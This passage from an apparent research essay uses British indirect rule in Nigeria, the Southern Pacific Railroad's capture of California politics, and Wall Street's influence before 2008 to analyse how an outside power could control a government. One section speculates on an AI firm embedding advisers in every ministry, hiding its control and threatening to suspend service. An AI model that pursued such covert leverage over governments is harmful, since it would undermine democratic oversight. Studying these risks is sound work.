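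A British resident in each province supervised the emirs. Lugard (1907), in *Northern Nigeria*, described the British government as the overlord that had to approve all appointments. The emirs' own judges heard most cases. Nine native courts could impose the death penalty, but the governor had to confirm each sentence. In 1928 the secretary of the Northern Provinces reminded British officers to advise or instruct an emir's officials only through the emir's representatives, according to the catalogue of the Bodleian Libraries' *Indirect Rule* papers.

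From 1904 the chiefs of Northern Nigeria had to hand over a quarter of their revenue to the British. Two years later British residents gained the power to assess what each community could pay and to appoint the headmen who collected it. *Northern Nigeria* describes the taxes as supporting the British and native administrations equally. Native treasuries later held the local share and, under British supervision, paid fixed salaries to officials and to the emirs, who had once lived off tribute and slave raids.

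Indirect rule was more expensive than people remember; it seems cheap because the British employed so few staff. Northern Nigeria spent between £250,000 and £500,000 a year in its first decade. Perham found that the largest single item was the frontier force, at £120,000 to £200,000, although those troops also served outside the region. British grants to cover the shortfall came to about £4 million by 1914.

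Within a few years of the conquest, religious rebels at the village of Satiru destroyed a small British force and killed both of the province's political officers. Most of the available troops were far away, so it was the ideal moment for the emirs to revolt. Yet the sultan of Sokoto sent his own men against the rebels, and the other great emirs declared their loyalty or offered help. One lesser emir promised to join the rebels if they succeeded, and another openly defied the British.

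Perham doubted that the emirs had grown fond of their conquerors so quickly. The fall of Kano had impressed them, and they were afraid of their own subjects. Once the British had broken the Fulani's reputation for invincibility, the emirs needed British support to keep their authority. This dependence allowed the British to push through changes that the ruling class disliked. Lugard banned slave trading and ended the legal status of slavery in a society whose wealth consisted largely of slaves, and he met surprisingly little resistance.

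### Chiefs by warrant

In southeastern Nigeria, most Igbo and Ibibio communities had no ruler comparable to an emir, so the British created chiefs by giving selected men warrants to sit on new local courts. These warrant chiefs had British backing but little standing of their own.

Late in 1929 a warrant chief named Okugo, acting on a district officer's orders, began counting people and livestock in Oloko. The government had recently started to tax men, and the price of palm products was falling. Market women concluded that they would be taxed next. When Okugo's messenger told a woman named Nwanyeruwa to count her goats and sheep, she asked whether anyone had counted his mother, and the two fought.

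Women came to Oloko from the surrounding countryside. They "sat on" the messenger, dancing and singing around his house all night in a customary form of protest, and then demanded Okugo's cap of office. The district officer threw them the cap, and Okugo got two years in prison for assault. The protests spread anyway, across 6,000 square miles inhabited by two million people. Women attacked native courts in sixteen places and wrecked or burned most of them. Troops killed eighteen women at Utu-Etim-Ekpo, and at Opobo they left 32 dead or dying.

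These details come from Perham's 1937 account, which Trask's *Riot or Rebellion* (2004) reprints. Perham called the events riots, but the historian Adu Boahen, whom Trask also quotes, insisted on "rebellion" and blamed direct taxation, the new courts and especially the warrant chiefs. The University of Kent's *The 'Women's War', 1929* also describes the chiefs as the target. According to Davies's *The Aba Women's Rebellion*, an official commission heard 485 witnesses, only about 100 of them women, and the government abolished the warrant chief system in 1930.

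The emirs' subjects were used to paying taxes and the southeasterners were not, so legitimacy may not fully explain the contrast with the north. But the women targeted the courts and the chief's cap, the visible signs of an authority that Britain had invented. Britain had much less success creating legitimacy for the chiefs than using what the emirs already had.

### The logic of the threat

Why would an outside power rely on threats instead of simply taking over? Padró i Miquel and Yared, in *The Political Economy of Indirect Control*, built a mathematical model of the problem in 2012. An outside power wants a local ruler to prevent disturbances such as riots or tax evasion. In each period it can either hold back or intervene:

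- If it holds back, the ruler privately decides whether to make a costly effort. Effort makes large disturbances less likely but can't rule them out, so the outside power never knows whether a riot was due to neglect or bad luck.
- If it intervenes, it suppresses disturbances itself and chooses how much force to use. More force hurts both sides.

Neither the ruler nor the outside power can commit to keeping a promise. If they dealt with each other only once, the ruler would make no effort to prevent disturbances, and the outside power would take over with as little force as possible. If they deal with each other repeatedly, they can reach a better outcome. The ruler tries to prevent disturbances because a large one may bring punishment. The outside power carries out the punishment, even when this harms its own interests, because otherwise the ruler would stop trying.

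A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. Let *c* be the cost of effort to the ruler and *L* his loss if punishment comes. Let *p* be the chance of punishment if he makes the effort, and *r* the chance if he doesn't. He makes the effort if

(*r* − *p*) × *L* ≥ *c*.

If a ruler loses 6 units of welfare by making an effort, and neglect raises his chance of punishment from 10 to 40 percent, the punishment must take away at least 20 units to deter neglect. A ruler who does everything right will still be punished in one period out of ten on average, so interventions continue even when the arrangement works as well as it can.

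The model also implies that harsh punishment is believable only if it will be short, because punishing also harms the outside power, which will do it only if it expects cooperation to resume soon. If the outside power could commit in advance, it would threaten to intervene forever.

British practice in India partly fits the model. Temporary administrators and regency councils look much like the model's interventions, and Britain went on deposing rulers for decades. But in the model, a ruler who is punished during normal times has merely been unlucky, while Iyer's results suggest that many of the kings Britain deposed had governed badly.

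### An AI firm in the resident's place

Padró i Miquel and Yared apply their model to Rome's client kingdoms, the Israeli–Palestinian conflict and the Chechen wars. None of these cases involves a company, and the model needs some adjustment if an AI firm is the outside power. The firm would intervene by suspending service. It would lose revenue as well as hurt the government, so a threat to cut off a ministry for a week would be more credible than a threat to cut it off permanently. But switching off a tax agency's software would not put the firm in charge of collecting taxes, whereas a British administrator who took over a princely state did collect them. The local ruler in the model also cannot retaliate, but a real government could. The model may work better with the roles reversed, with a government threatening to take control of an AI firm if a serious accident occurs, because it cannot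 see how careful the firm is being.

Other parts of the British method would be easier for an AI firm to copy. Dufferin had to find a European for every branch of the Egyptian administration, and district officers in India moved on before they knew their districts. An AI firm could put the same adviser in every office at once, with access to all the files and no transfers. Even without a formal doctrine requiring them to follow its advice, ministers could find that advice very hard to refuse if those who ignored it would probably fail at their jobs and be replaced.

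An AI firm would find it harder to rule through a government's legitimacy than Britain did in Egypt. Cromer exercised British control openly. The garrison was in plain sight, and members of Parliament asked questions about the Granville doctrine. The khedive had inherited his position and could keep it even though everyone knew who gave the advice. An elected minister who openly took orders from a company would soon lose the public trust that made her useful to it, so the firm would have to hide its control.

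The biggest difference is that the British had an army and an AI firm would not. In all three places soldiers arrived before advisers, so these cases are good evidence of how a conqueror chooses to govern but tell us very little about how a company without troops could reach that position. The emirs' loyalty suggests one possible way, since a government afraid of its own people could come to need a firm's help to stay in office. But when Abbas dismissed his ministers in 1893, Cromer already had a garrison in Cairo and could send for more troops. A firm whose allies in a cabinet had just lost their jobs would have only its contracts to rely on, and the new ministers might be able to cancel those.

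## The Southern Pacific Railroad in California, 1869 to 1911

For some thirty years, many Californians believed that the Southern Pacific Railroad picked their governors, judges and regulators. The railroad was more like an AI firm than the British residents were, because it had no garrison. It was also a private company selling a service that the state could not do without, and it had to work through elections that it could not cancel.

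The Southern Pacific grew out of the Central Pacific, which built the western part of the first transcontinental railroad with generous public subsidies and finished it in 1869. The Sacramento merchants Collis Huntington, Leland Stanford, Charles Crocker and Mark Hopkins ran it. Stanford won election as governor in 1861, so the railroad and the state government were close from the start.

### Farmers, towns and freight rates

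The railroad soon controlled nearly all transport into, out of and within California, as Gendzel recounts in *The People versus the Octopus*. It based its rates on the market price of the goods rather than the cost of carrying them, so when a crop sold for more, the railroad charged more to ship it and took most of the farmer's gain.

Towns needed a rail connection, and the company made them pay for one in land and money. In 1872 Crocker told the Los Angeles City Council that if it refused his terms, he would "make the grass grow in the streets of your city." Daggett (1922), in *Chapters on the History of the Southern Pacific*, found that legislators whose districts still had no railroad heeded a similar warning that hostile laws would slow construction.

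Many people who depended on the railroad disliked it. In 1871 the Stockton Independent claimed that nobody in any town along the company's lines had a good word for it, apart from its paid agents. The public's dependence gave the railroad leverage while leaving thousands of customers with a shared grievance against it.

### A regulator with the powers of a czar

In 1876 the legislature created a board to stop unfair railroad charges. The railroads refused to file the reports it asked for. Two years later the legislature replaced the board with a single commissioner, who did little beyond collecting statistics.

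Drought, unemployment and falling income from silver mines then gave the railroad's critics their chance. California called a convention to write a new constitution, and 51 of its 152 delegates came from the Workingmen's Party, according to LibreTexts' *The Constitution of 1879*. The convention created an elected three-member commission that could set rates, inspect the railroads' books and decide how they kept their accounts. Disobedience was punishable by fines or prison. The company's general manager wrote to Huntington about the constitution twice in May 1879, nine days apart. The source notes in The Spatial History Project's *Railroaded* describe the letters as moving from near despair to guarded hope.

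That hope proved justified. Of the first three commissioners, J. S. Cone was a rich rancher who had long been friendly with Stanford. C. J. Beerstecher was a San Francisco lawyer from the labor movement whose practice earned him perhaps $50 a month. George Stoneman was a Democrat with a reputation for defending the public. None treated the commission as a full-time job, and Cone and Stoneman spent five or six days a month on it.

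Stoneman once tried to examine the railroad's books. He said they were all Greek to him, and he had no authority to hire an expert. The commission adopted the company's accounting system unchanged and most of its existing rates. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the commissioners had formal authority but almost no chance of learning enough to use it.

In February 1881 the commissioners agreed to lower passenger fares and to cut some freight rates, mainly on farm products from northern California. Cone, one of the commissioners, took the figures to the railroad's offices for comment. Stanford wanted to leave for Europe, and Cone did not want to delay him. The company accepted the freight cuts, and in return Cone agreed not to press the lower fares before October. Daggett found no evidence that the other commissioners had authorized Cone to negotiate.

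The commission did not return to fares until August 1882. It set a new maximum in September and suspended it in October. Stoneman then resigned, and Beerstecher stopped coming to meetings. In two years and seven months, the commission achieved nothing on rates except the cuts the railroad had conceded to Cone.

Meanwhile two of the commissioners had made money. Beerstecher ended his term at least $12,000 richer, which he explained by saying that he had saved his entire $4,000 salary every year. Cone bought about 34,000 acres of railroad land for $29,000. He also bought a ranch and resold it within months to the Southern Pacific's treasurer, at a profit of about $100,000. A committee of the legislature concluded that only bribery could explain Beerstecher's conduct, and that Cone had sacrificed the state's interests to his friendship with Stanford. Daggett considered the evidence circumstantial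 but convincing.

The commission's record is much better evidence of capture than Olney's letter of 1892, because the constitution stated the commission's purpose, the commission did not carry it out, and the company did large favors for one of the commissioners responsible, Cone, and probably bribed another. Cone might have sided with the railroad without any favors, since he already shared the outlook of big business.

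The company still took the commission's powers seriously and had reason to win over its members, because their formal authority could ruin the railroad. When a settler named Wilson applied to buy part of the land that Cone wanted, the railroad's land agent turned him away, explaining that the new constitution had given Cone and his colleagues more power than the czar of Russia had and that he could not risk a quarrel with them.

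The Southern Pacific's hold on the commission was not permanent. By 1896 the company was suing the commissioners in federal court (*Southern Pac. Co. v. Board of Railroad Com'rs of California*, Circuit Court, N.D. California), which it would hardly have needed to do if it still controlled them.

### What Huntington wrote to Colton

The best evidence of the company's methods comes from Huntington's letters to David Colton. Colton, a former politician, joined the owners in 1874 and looked after their finances in San Francisco while Huntington worked in New York and Washington. After Colton died in 1878, his partners accused him of embezzlement and made his widow hand over much of what he had left her. She sued them in 1882 and lost, but the case made several years of the letters public.

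The letters show Huntington lobbying Congress almost constantly. He tried to arrange a free trip to California for 25 southern members. In March 1877 he reported that he had gotten exactly the Senate railroad committee he wanted. He told Colton to get rid of a hostile San Francisco congressman named Piper, if necessary by running a second Democrat to split the vote. He thought a man who could bring friends in Washington over to the railroad's side was worth a salary of $10,000 to $20,000. He wrote of one difficult session that "the boys are very hungry and it will cost considerably to be saved."

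Huntington later denied that such phrases meant anything improper and said he had told his people never to use money illegally. But he once argued that if an official with the power to do great evil would do right only if bribed, "it is a man's duty to go up and bribe the judge."

Nobody outside the company could trace the money. Its general and legal expenses averaged more than $500,000 a year between 1875 and 1885, or roughly 2 to 3 percent of the Central Pacific's gross earnings in the years for which Daggett gives figures. Much of that must have paid for ordinary legal work. But Huntington would give an agent $5,000 or $10,000 at a time without asking where it went, and stockholders excused the missing receipts at their meetings. When federal investigators asked about the payments in 1887, Stanford replied only that the company would leave any disputed ones out of its settlement with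 the government.

Daggett had little sympathy for the railroad's owners, but he thought the public had probably overestimated how many votes they bought. Bribery was clumsy and hard to hide. The railroad could instead offer a man a job or a lower freight rate, or hire a member of Congress as its lawyer while a bill was pending. Legislators and judges were widely known to travel on free passes, which the 1879 constitution prohibited for state officeholders.

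The company cultivated the press in much the same way. Gendzel writes that its agents paid editors or did them favors in return for friendly coverage. Huntington said of one Sacramento newspaper that if he owned it, he would "control it or burn it." He also liked to have favorable articles sent to Congress without the railroad's name attached.

Huntington's letters are good evidence of what he wanted and how hard he tried, but weaker evidence that he succeeded. In 1878 he spent months fighting the Thurman Act, a federal law that made the railroads set money aside to repay their government loans. Congress, which he called the worst set of men ever brought together, passed it anyway.

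### Choosing the candidates

A company that wins over one official has to start again when someone else takes the job, so it can save effort by helping to decide who runs for office.

In 1890 Huntington forced Stanford out of the company's presidency after a long dispute, partly over Stanford's election to the US Senate in place of one of Huntington's friends. Huntington then told a reporter that even a man who wanted to be a constable thought he first needed permission from the railroad's offices in San Francisco. Huntington was trying to embarrass Stanford, but Stanford did not deny the claim.

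The company stayed in politics despite Huntington's promise that it would leave, and its political work passed to William Herrin, its chief counsel. Reformers called his operation the "political bureau." In a 1908 statement in the newspaper archive YoreAnaheim, they said the bureau controlled the state's Republican organization.

Before 1910, party conventions rather than voters chose the candidates for governor. In September 1906 the Republican convention at Santa Cruz dropped the sitting governor, George Pardee, in favor of James Gillett by 519½ votes to 233½ (*Gillett for Governor*, Anaheim Gazette, 1906). Fewer than 800 delegate votes thus chose the nominee of the stronger party, who went on to win the election. Swift (1999), in *'Shame of California' was set in Santa Cruz*, recalled that railroad lobbyists helped arrange the result. The convention also nominated a local man, Warren Porter,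 for lieutenant governor, which became important three years later.

When the new legislature met in 1907, a Los Angeles spokesman accused two of the railroad's lobbyists of directing the majority in both houses, according to a local report in YoreAnaheim. That year two newspapermen, Chester Rowell and Edward Dickson, founded the Lincoln-Roosevelt League to end the railroad's control of the Republican Party.

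The league soon saw how the party organization could control a convention. According to a hostile newspaper in the YoreAnaheim archive, the organization appointed 24 delegates itself in one 1908 contest. Together with 21 elected allies, they outvoted everyone else and chose the delegates to the national convention. The league did better when Republicans voted directly. In the legislative primaries that August, the league and the organization won 33 nominations each, according to another report in YoreAnaheim.

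### How sixteen senators ran a chamber of forty

The journalist Franklin Hichborn, who sided with the reformers, covered the next session in *Story of the Session of the California Legislature of 1909*. Hichborn (1909) counted 21 of the 40 state senators as opponents of the party organization, which he called "the machine." He counted 16 as members of it and three as doubtful or waiting to join the winners. The machine still got its way on most of the important bills.

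It managed this by controlling how the Senate organized itself. By custom, the majority party's caucus decided who would hold the Senate's own offices. The Republican caucus had thirty senators, and sixteen of them sided with the machine, so 40 percent of the chamber was enough to decide who held those offices. The reformers also let Porter, now lieutenant governor, choose almost all the committees, although they had the votes to take that power away from him.

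The committees then decided which bills advanced. One Senate committee held a bill for direct primary elections from January 8 to February 16. An Assembly committee held a set of criminal-law reforms for 67 days, although the rules allowed only ten. A weak railroad bill that suited the machine came out of its Assembly committee in one day.

The Senate had already rejected a stronger railroad bill. Some senators opposed it because they thought its method of setting rates was unconstitutional. One of them, Senator Burnett, said he had voted for the weak bill on the understanding that a constitutional amendment would follow and settle the question. The machine's votes then defeated the amendment.

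Hichborn was a partisan of the reformers, but he put much of the blame for their defeats on them, because they had no leaders and did not know what they wanted their laws to contain. They had a plan for one bill, a ban on racetrack gambling, and they passed it. In the fights they lost, a well-organized minority beat a disorganized majority, which takes less power than controlling the legislature.

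The machine weakened the primary bill by removing a statewide vote on US senators. But the law that passed still let party members choose their candidates for governor, which was almost all the railroad's opponents needed.

### Johnson's campaign and the laws of 1911

California first used the direct primary in 1910, according to Social Studies Fact Cards. The league's candidate was Hiram Johnson, who had made his name prosecuting corruption in San Francisco. His father was a politician with railroad support. W. W. Norton's *The Progressive Movement and Its Impact on California Politics* says Johnson campaigned across the state on a single issue, the Southern Pacific. He won the Republican primary in August and the governorship in November, by about 177,000 votes to 155,000.

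Neither major candidate defended the railroad, so the election was not a simple vote for or against it. The Democrat, Theodore Bell, had run against the company in 1906 and lost. Johnson falsely accused him of accepting its support, according to History News Network's *Why Did California Adopt the Recall?* Johnson's Republican rivals attacked the railroad too. Fox and Hounds Daily's *After 100 Years, It's Time To Stop Bashing The Railroad* (2011), an opinion piece, argues that the company's influence was already fading. It also points out that oil companies, farmers, banks, grocers and manufacturers, all unhappy customers of the railroad, backed Johnson.

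Johnson and his allies expected the company to recover, so they used their first session to make its old methods harder. The legislature proposed three ways for voters to act without it:

- Under the initiative, citizens could put a law on the ballot by collecting signatures equal to 8 percent of the last vote for governor.
- Under the referendum, signatures equal to 5 percent could suspend a new law until the public voted on it.
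- Under the recall, signatures equal to 12 percent of the last vote for an office could force its holder to face the voters early.

The most disputed question was whether voters should be able to recall judges. Reformers thought the courts had been essential to the railroad's power, while opponents feared for judicial independence. Then four justices of the state supreme court signed an order to rehear one of the San Francisco corruption cases. The public was furious, and legislators voted 106 to 14 for a recall that included judges.

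Voters passed 22 of the 23 amendments on the ballot in October 1911, including one that gave women the vote. Three of them gave more members and more power to the Railroad Commission, which Tulloch (1911) called "very inoffensive" in *The Victory for Recall in California*. In December the California Legislature's *Public Utilities Act* (1911) extended the commission's authority to public utilities in general.

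The reforms ended the Southern Pacific's political machine, but money still influenced politics, and companies soon learned to use the new tools. In the 1920s, Gendzel writes, private power companies spent more than half a million dollars to defeat three initiatives for a state-owned electricity system.

### How strong was the railroad?

Cartoonists drew the Southern Pacific as an octopus, and historians have argued for decades over whether the picture was accurate. William Deverell's book *Railroad Crossing* found the company much weaker than its image, according to a review by Kornweibel (1995) in a San Diego history journal. The railroad wanted federal money for a deep-water harbor at Santa Monica and lost to the supporters of San Pedro. It also lost its dispute with the federal government over repaying its loans. Newspapers criticized it almost from the beginning. For forty years, nearly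 every political faction found it useful to attack the railroad and so had a reason to exaggerate its power.

Richard Orsi's *Sunset Limited* defends the company more directly. According to Ingram Academic's summary, Orsi found that the railroad tied its success to the region's growth. That may well be true, but a region can have good services and still be under outside control, as in the Indian princely states.

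Richard White, who read Huntington's correspondence, accepts that the railroad had political fixers. *Richard White on Frank Norris, The Octopus, and the Southern Pacific Railroad* describes them as bumbling and their employers as quarrelsome and often inept, "a group of fat men in an Octopus suit." The letters about Colton and Stanford make this easy to believe. But the railroad only had to be better organized than its opponents, which were a part-time commission in 1881 and a majority without a leader in 1909.

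Opponents of the railroad were already campaigning through established parties in the period that R. Hal Williams covers in his history of California's Democrats, which Gendzel cites. The opponents failed repeatedly, but the company could never keep the subject out of politics.

The case against the first commission still holds, as does the evidence of Huntington's intentions, which he wrote himself. The Santa Cruz convention and the 1909 session show a party machine at work, but the railroad's exact share in it is harder to establish because most of the detail comes from its enemies. The company captured its regulator for several years and probably, at times, enough of the state government to count as state capture, but it did not control everything. It never had the final say over California, since it kept losing in Washington and could not keep its power once its allies lost office.

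The reversal took about thirty years from the first commission. It was possible partly because the railroad's power depended on party nominations, and an ordinary state law could change how parties nominated. The railroad's customers were also rich enough to pay for a campaign against it. Opponents could turn to federal regulators as well. In 1910, Los Angeles merchants challenged a new charge of $2.50 per railcar before the state commission and then won their case at the federal Interstate Commerce Commission, according to SNAC's *Board of Railroad Commissioners of the State of California*.

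The company also had little reason to fight to the end. Kornweibel notes that by 1910 even some of its executives could support rate regulation. A railroad with regulated rates was still profitable, and its owners had wanted money from the government, not to run it. The company also had no soldiers. In May 1880, seven men died in a land dispute at Mussel Slough after the company sent a US marshal and hired gunmen there. But the marshal was a federal officer, and the railroad could use his authority only while the law was on its side.

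Finally, the railroad could not credibly threaten to leave, because its tracks and land were in California and it would have lost money every day its trains didn't run. An AI firm could cut off a government's service from abroad, and the state would have no tracks or trains to seize.

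## Wall Street and Washington before and after the 2008 crisis

The Southern Pacific had one management, and its opponents knew whom to blame. From the 1980s to 2008, presidents, legislators and regulators from both parties repeatedly gave American banks and investment firms much of what they wanted, even though the firms were rivals and no single company was in charge.

Simon Johnson had been chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, which lends to countries in financial trouble. In *The Quiet Coup* (2009), an article in The Atlantic, he argued that finance had captured the American government much as business elites capture governments in poorer countries. In those countries, a few well-connected tycoons make ever riskier bets and expect their political friends to cover the losses. That July, Johnson (2009) repeated the argument to a committee of the House of Representatives.

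### Belief, careers and money

Johnson thought old-fashioned bribery probably played only a minor part in Washington. Banks and securities firms were among the biggest campaign contributors, but at the height of their influence they did not have to buy favors the way a tobacco company might. Officials already believed that large financial firms and the free flow of capital were crucial to America's position in the world.

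People also moved between Wall Street and Washington. Robert Rubin, once co-chairman of the investment bank Goldman Sachs, became Treasury secretary under Bill Clinton and later took a senior post at Citigroup. Henry Paulson ran Goldman Sachs before he became Treasury secretary under George W. Bush. Alan Greenspan chaired the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, and then became a consultant to the bond investor Pimco. Johnson remembered an early 2008 meeting of senior policymakers from rich countries where the chair said that working as an investment banker was the best preparation for running a central bank, and the others generally agreed.

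The money came from a long boom in finance. According to the article in The Atlantic, the financial sector never earned more than 16 percent of domestic corporate profits between 1973 and 1985. Its share was 19 percent in 1986, ranged from 21 to 30 percent in the 1990s, and reached 41 percent in the 2000s. Average pay in finance was between 99 and 108 percent of the average for all private industries from 1948 to 1982, and had risen to 181 percent by 2007.

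These figures show how rich finance became, but they are weak evidence of capture. Johnson also attributes the boom to volatile interest rates, which made bond trading more profitable, to new kinds of securities, and to an aging population with retirement savings to invest. In his account, favorable policies made finance richer, and that wealth then gave it more political influence.

### Decisions that suited the banks

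In 1998 Brooksley Born, head of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, tried to regulate derivatives that firms traded privately rather than on an exchange. These derivatives included credit-default swaps, which work like insurance against a borrower's failure to repay. Others in government ignored her or dismissed her proposal, and in 2000 Congress banned regulating these swaps. The insurer AIG went on to sell underpriced protection on more than $400 billion of securities. By the spring of 2009 the government had committed about $180 billion to rescuing it.

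In 1999 Congress repealed Depression-era rules that separated ordinary banks from investment banks. The law professor James Kwak recounts in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014) that the Federal Reserve had already let banks expand into the securities business through a series of decisions. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission allowed big investment banks to use their own models to calculate their capital, which made it easier for them to borrow more. In return, the commission received new powers to oversee the banks, but it hardly used them.

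One regulator helped a bank win a lawsuit. In 1992 a Californian named Barbara Smiley sued Citibank over late fees on her credit card. While the case was in court, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, Citibank's main federal regulator, proposed a rule that classified late fees as interest. That meant the fees were subject only to the law of South Dakota, where Citibank had based its credit card business. Twenty-five states supported Smiley and fifteen supported Citibank. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator and ruled for the bank.

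Johnson thought the rescues of 2008 followed the same pattern. In March, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York helped broker the sale of the failing investment bank Bear Stearns to JPMorgan Chase, whose chief executive sat on the New York Fed's board. In September, Paulson asked Congress for $700 billion to buy bad assets from banks, with no conditions and no review by the courts. The House of Representatives voted the first bill down, but an amended version became law on October 3. The Treasury then used the money to buy shares in the banks instead.

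The Treasury accepted much worse terms than the investor Warren Buffett had a few weeks earlier. Buffett got 10 percent interest on his investment in Goldman Sachs, while the Treasury got 5 percent. Both also received warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a set price. *The Value of Connections in Turbulent Times* (Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, 2013) cites a Bloomberg calculation that the warrants from the government's 25 largest investments were worth $13.8 billion, but would have been worth $130.8 billion on Buffett's terms. The Treasury had a reason to be generous. It wanted healthy banks to take the money too, so that accepting it would not mark a bank as weak.

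### How regulators come to think like bankers

Kwak calls the process behind such decisions cultural capture, in which regulators adopt an industry's outlook through social pressures that have little to do with bribes or good arguments. He describes three such pressures and draws on laboratory and field experiments for each.

People trust members of their own group more, even when groups are assigned at random. The Swiss army assigned officers in training to platoons at random, and they still trusted members of their own platoon more than other officers. Bank regulators had several reasons to see bankers as their own group. Many regulators would later work in finance, and few had taken the job to protect customers, because before 2010 no federal agency had consumer protection as its main job. When staff setting up a new consumer agency visited a large bank in 2010, a bank executive mistook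 an employee of the bank's existing regulator for one of them. The employee replied, "No, I'm one of you."

People also defer to those with high status, whatever the status is based on. In one experiment, players offered more money to people researchers had labeled "stars" after a trivia quiz, though the labels were effectively random. Finance had money, glamour and the support of Nobel Prize-winning economists. At one point, 40 percent of the Princeton seniors who went straight into jobs chose finance. A regulator who couldn't follow the mathematics of a new risk model had good reason to assume that its famous supporters understood it.

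Finally, people find it harder to disappoint someone they know and will meet again. Supermarket cashiers worked faster when productive colleagues stood behind them, but only if they often shared shifts. The blogger Steve Randy Waldman left a 2009 meeting with Treasury officials feeling more sympathy for them, though the only material benefit was cookies. He wrote, "I have been corrupted, a little."

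In Aghion and Tirole's terms, cultural capture would lead an official to overestimate how closely an adviser's aims match her own. She would not feel pressured or outmatched, so she would see little need for a second opinion.

In *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, Kwak (2016) does not claim that he can prove this happened. He concedes that regulatory decisions always have more than one sufficient cause and that data on regulators' social lives are hard to find. He also concedes that the case falls short of capture as Carpenter and Moss define it, because many people could reasonably have believed at the time that freer markets would make credit cheaper, even though the results were bad.

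Some decisions are harder to defend, such as when one agency let the lender IndyMac backdate a capital injection. This made IndyMac appear sounder than it was and let it avoid extra restrictions. Kwak has since told ProMarket that he thinks cultural capture has become less common.

### Lobbying and risky mortgages

Two studies tested parts of the argument with data. In *A Fistful of Dollars* (2011), Igan, Mishra and Tressel asked whether mortgage lenders that lobbied the federal government behaved differently from those that didn't. They matched lobbying reports to the mortgage records of almost 9,000 lenders in 378 metropolitan areas. They counted only lobbying on bills about mortgage lending and securitization (bundling loans and selling them to investors). The matched lenders spent roughly half a billion dollars lobbying on these issues between 1999 and 2006.

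The lobbying lenders made larger loans relative to borrowers' incomes. The average loan in the sample was 1.97 times the borrower's yearly income, and the ratio was about 0.15 higher at lobbying lenders after adjustments for location, year and type of lender. For a household earning $50,000, that is an extra $7,500 of debt. Lenders that lobbied only on other financial issues showed no such increase, so lobbying in general probably doesn't explain the result. When states passed laws against predatory lending, lobbying lenders tightened their standards more than others did, which suggests they had been lending more loosely before.

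By 2008, more borrowers had fallen behind on their payments in areas where lenders that lobbied had expanded fastest. These lenders' shares lost 37 percent more than market movements would predict when the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, and gained 27 percent when the government announced its bailout program. They were also more likely to receive bailout money, even after accounting for size.

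It is less clear that lobbying made the lending riskier. Igan and colleagues warn that reckless lenders may have had more reason to lobby. They report that 93 percent of the bills to tighten regulation between 1999 and 2006 never became law, but most bills in Congress fail regardless of lobbying.

The lenders may also have believed that their loans were safe and told Congress so in good faith, but two findings count against this. The gap in loan size grew between 2005 and 2007, as signs of trouble in the housing market appeared. Lobbying lenders also increased the share of loans they sold to others faster than their competitors did, although they would have had more reason to keep the loans if they were confident in them.

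### What it was worth to know Timothy Geithner

In the second study, Acemoglu and colleagues, including Johnson and Kwak, asked whether financial firms whose executives knew Timothy Geithner benefited from the news that Barack Obama would nominate him as Treasury secretary. Geithner was then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The news leaked on Friday, November 21, 2008, about an hour before the stock market closed.

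The study covered 603 firms and measured their connections to Geithner in three ways: meetings with their executives in his official diary, executives who sat on the same nonprofit boards as he did, and headquarters in New York City. Citigroup had the most meetings, with 34. The government rescued Citigroup that same weekend, so the main tests left out the 10% of firms whose share prices had moved most closely with Citigroup's.

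For each firm they calculated an abnormal return, the part of a share's gain that the overall market does not explain:

abnormal return = *R* − (*a* + *b* × *M*).

*R* is the firm's actual return and *M* is the market's. The numbers *a* and *b* come from the previous year's trading and describe how the share usually moves with the market. For example, if *a* is zero and *b* is 1.5, the share would be expected to rise 9 percent when the market rises 6 percent. If it rises 15 percent instead, the abnormal return is 15 − 9, or 6 percent.

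Connected firms gained about 6 percent relative to other financial firms after the first full day of trading and about 12 percent after ten days. When Geithner's nomination ran into trouble over taxes in January 2009, connected firms lost value, though the effect was smaller and less certain.

Acemoglu and colleagues reject corruption as the explanation, because even Geithner's critics considered him honest. They also say the result can't be explained by cultural capture, an idea that two of them, Johnson and Kwak, had done much to popularize. A Treasury secretary who thought like a banker would help all large banks, but the study compared connected firms with unconnected ones of similar size. Acemoglu and colleagues think investors expected Geithner to rely on people he knew at a time when he had to act fast and with little oversight. The crisis may explain why their result differs from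 that of an earlier study, which put the value of firms' ties to Dick Cheney, Bush's vice president, at zero.

The result has limits. Only 12 firms in the main tests had met Geithner and only eight shared a board with him, although the New York measure included 34. Share prices also show what investors expected, which may differ from what Geithner did.

### Honest mistakes and dependence

Perhaps officials and bankers both misjudged the risks. Many bankers lost money on their own bets, which is hard to explain if they knew the risks and had fooled the government. Merrill Lynch, for example, bought heavily into mortgage securities at the peak of the market. But its chief executive, Stanley O'Neal, left in 2007 with a severance package worth $162 million, so executives could still be paid well after making mistakes that ruined their firms.

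Regulators had also heard the objections. When the Comptroller's office proposed in 2003 to override more state laws on behalf of national banks, it received over 2,700 letters. The great majority of those that were not form letters opposed the plan, but the office kept the plan's central provision. Honest error can explain one such decision, but it explains less well why the errors so consistently favored the banks.

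Political scientists offer another explanation, structural power, in which a government may rescue banks because the economy cannot function without them, even if no banker asks for help. Duck of Minerva's *Structural Power and Contemporary Politics* reports that countries with larger financial sectors paid for larger bailouts relative to their economies. Woll (2016) compared rescue negotiations in several countries and found that differences in lobbying could not explain the differences between bailouts. Finance was strongest where banks failed to organize, because the government was left to carry the burden.

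The banks also depended on the government. Large American banks earned most of their money at home and could not risk defying their regulators, whereas HSBC had a strong bargaining position with the British government because Britain was a fairly small part of its business. Paulson was able to press nine of the American banks into accepting $125 billion of government capital, and taxpayers got a share of the later gains.

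The failure of Lehman Brothers on September 15, 2008, counts against the idea of a quiet coup. A government controlled by Wall Street would probably not have let one of Wall Street's best-known firms go bankrupt. Lending to American financial firms then almost stopped overnight, and officials quickly rescued AIG. Fear of a collapse explains why they rescued AIG after letting Lehman fail better than loyalty to bankers does.

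Structural power explains why there was a rescue, but not why it was so generous. The government could have taken over the weakest banks, wiped out their shareholders and replaced their managers, as it routinely did with smaller banks. Johnson urged it to do so. Officials had a choice about the terms of the rescue, so their beliefs and friendships are more likely to have influenced those terms than the decision to step in.

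### Reform over the industry's objections

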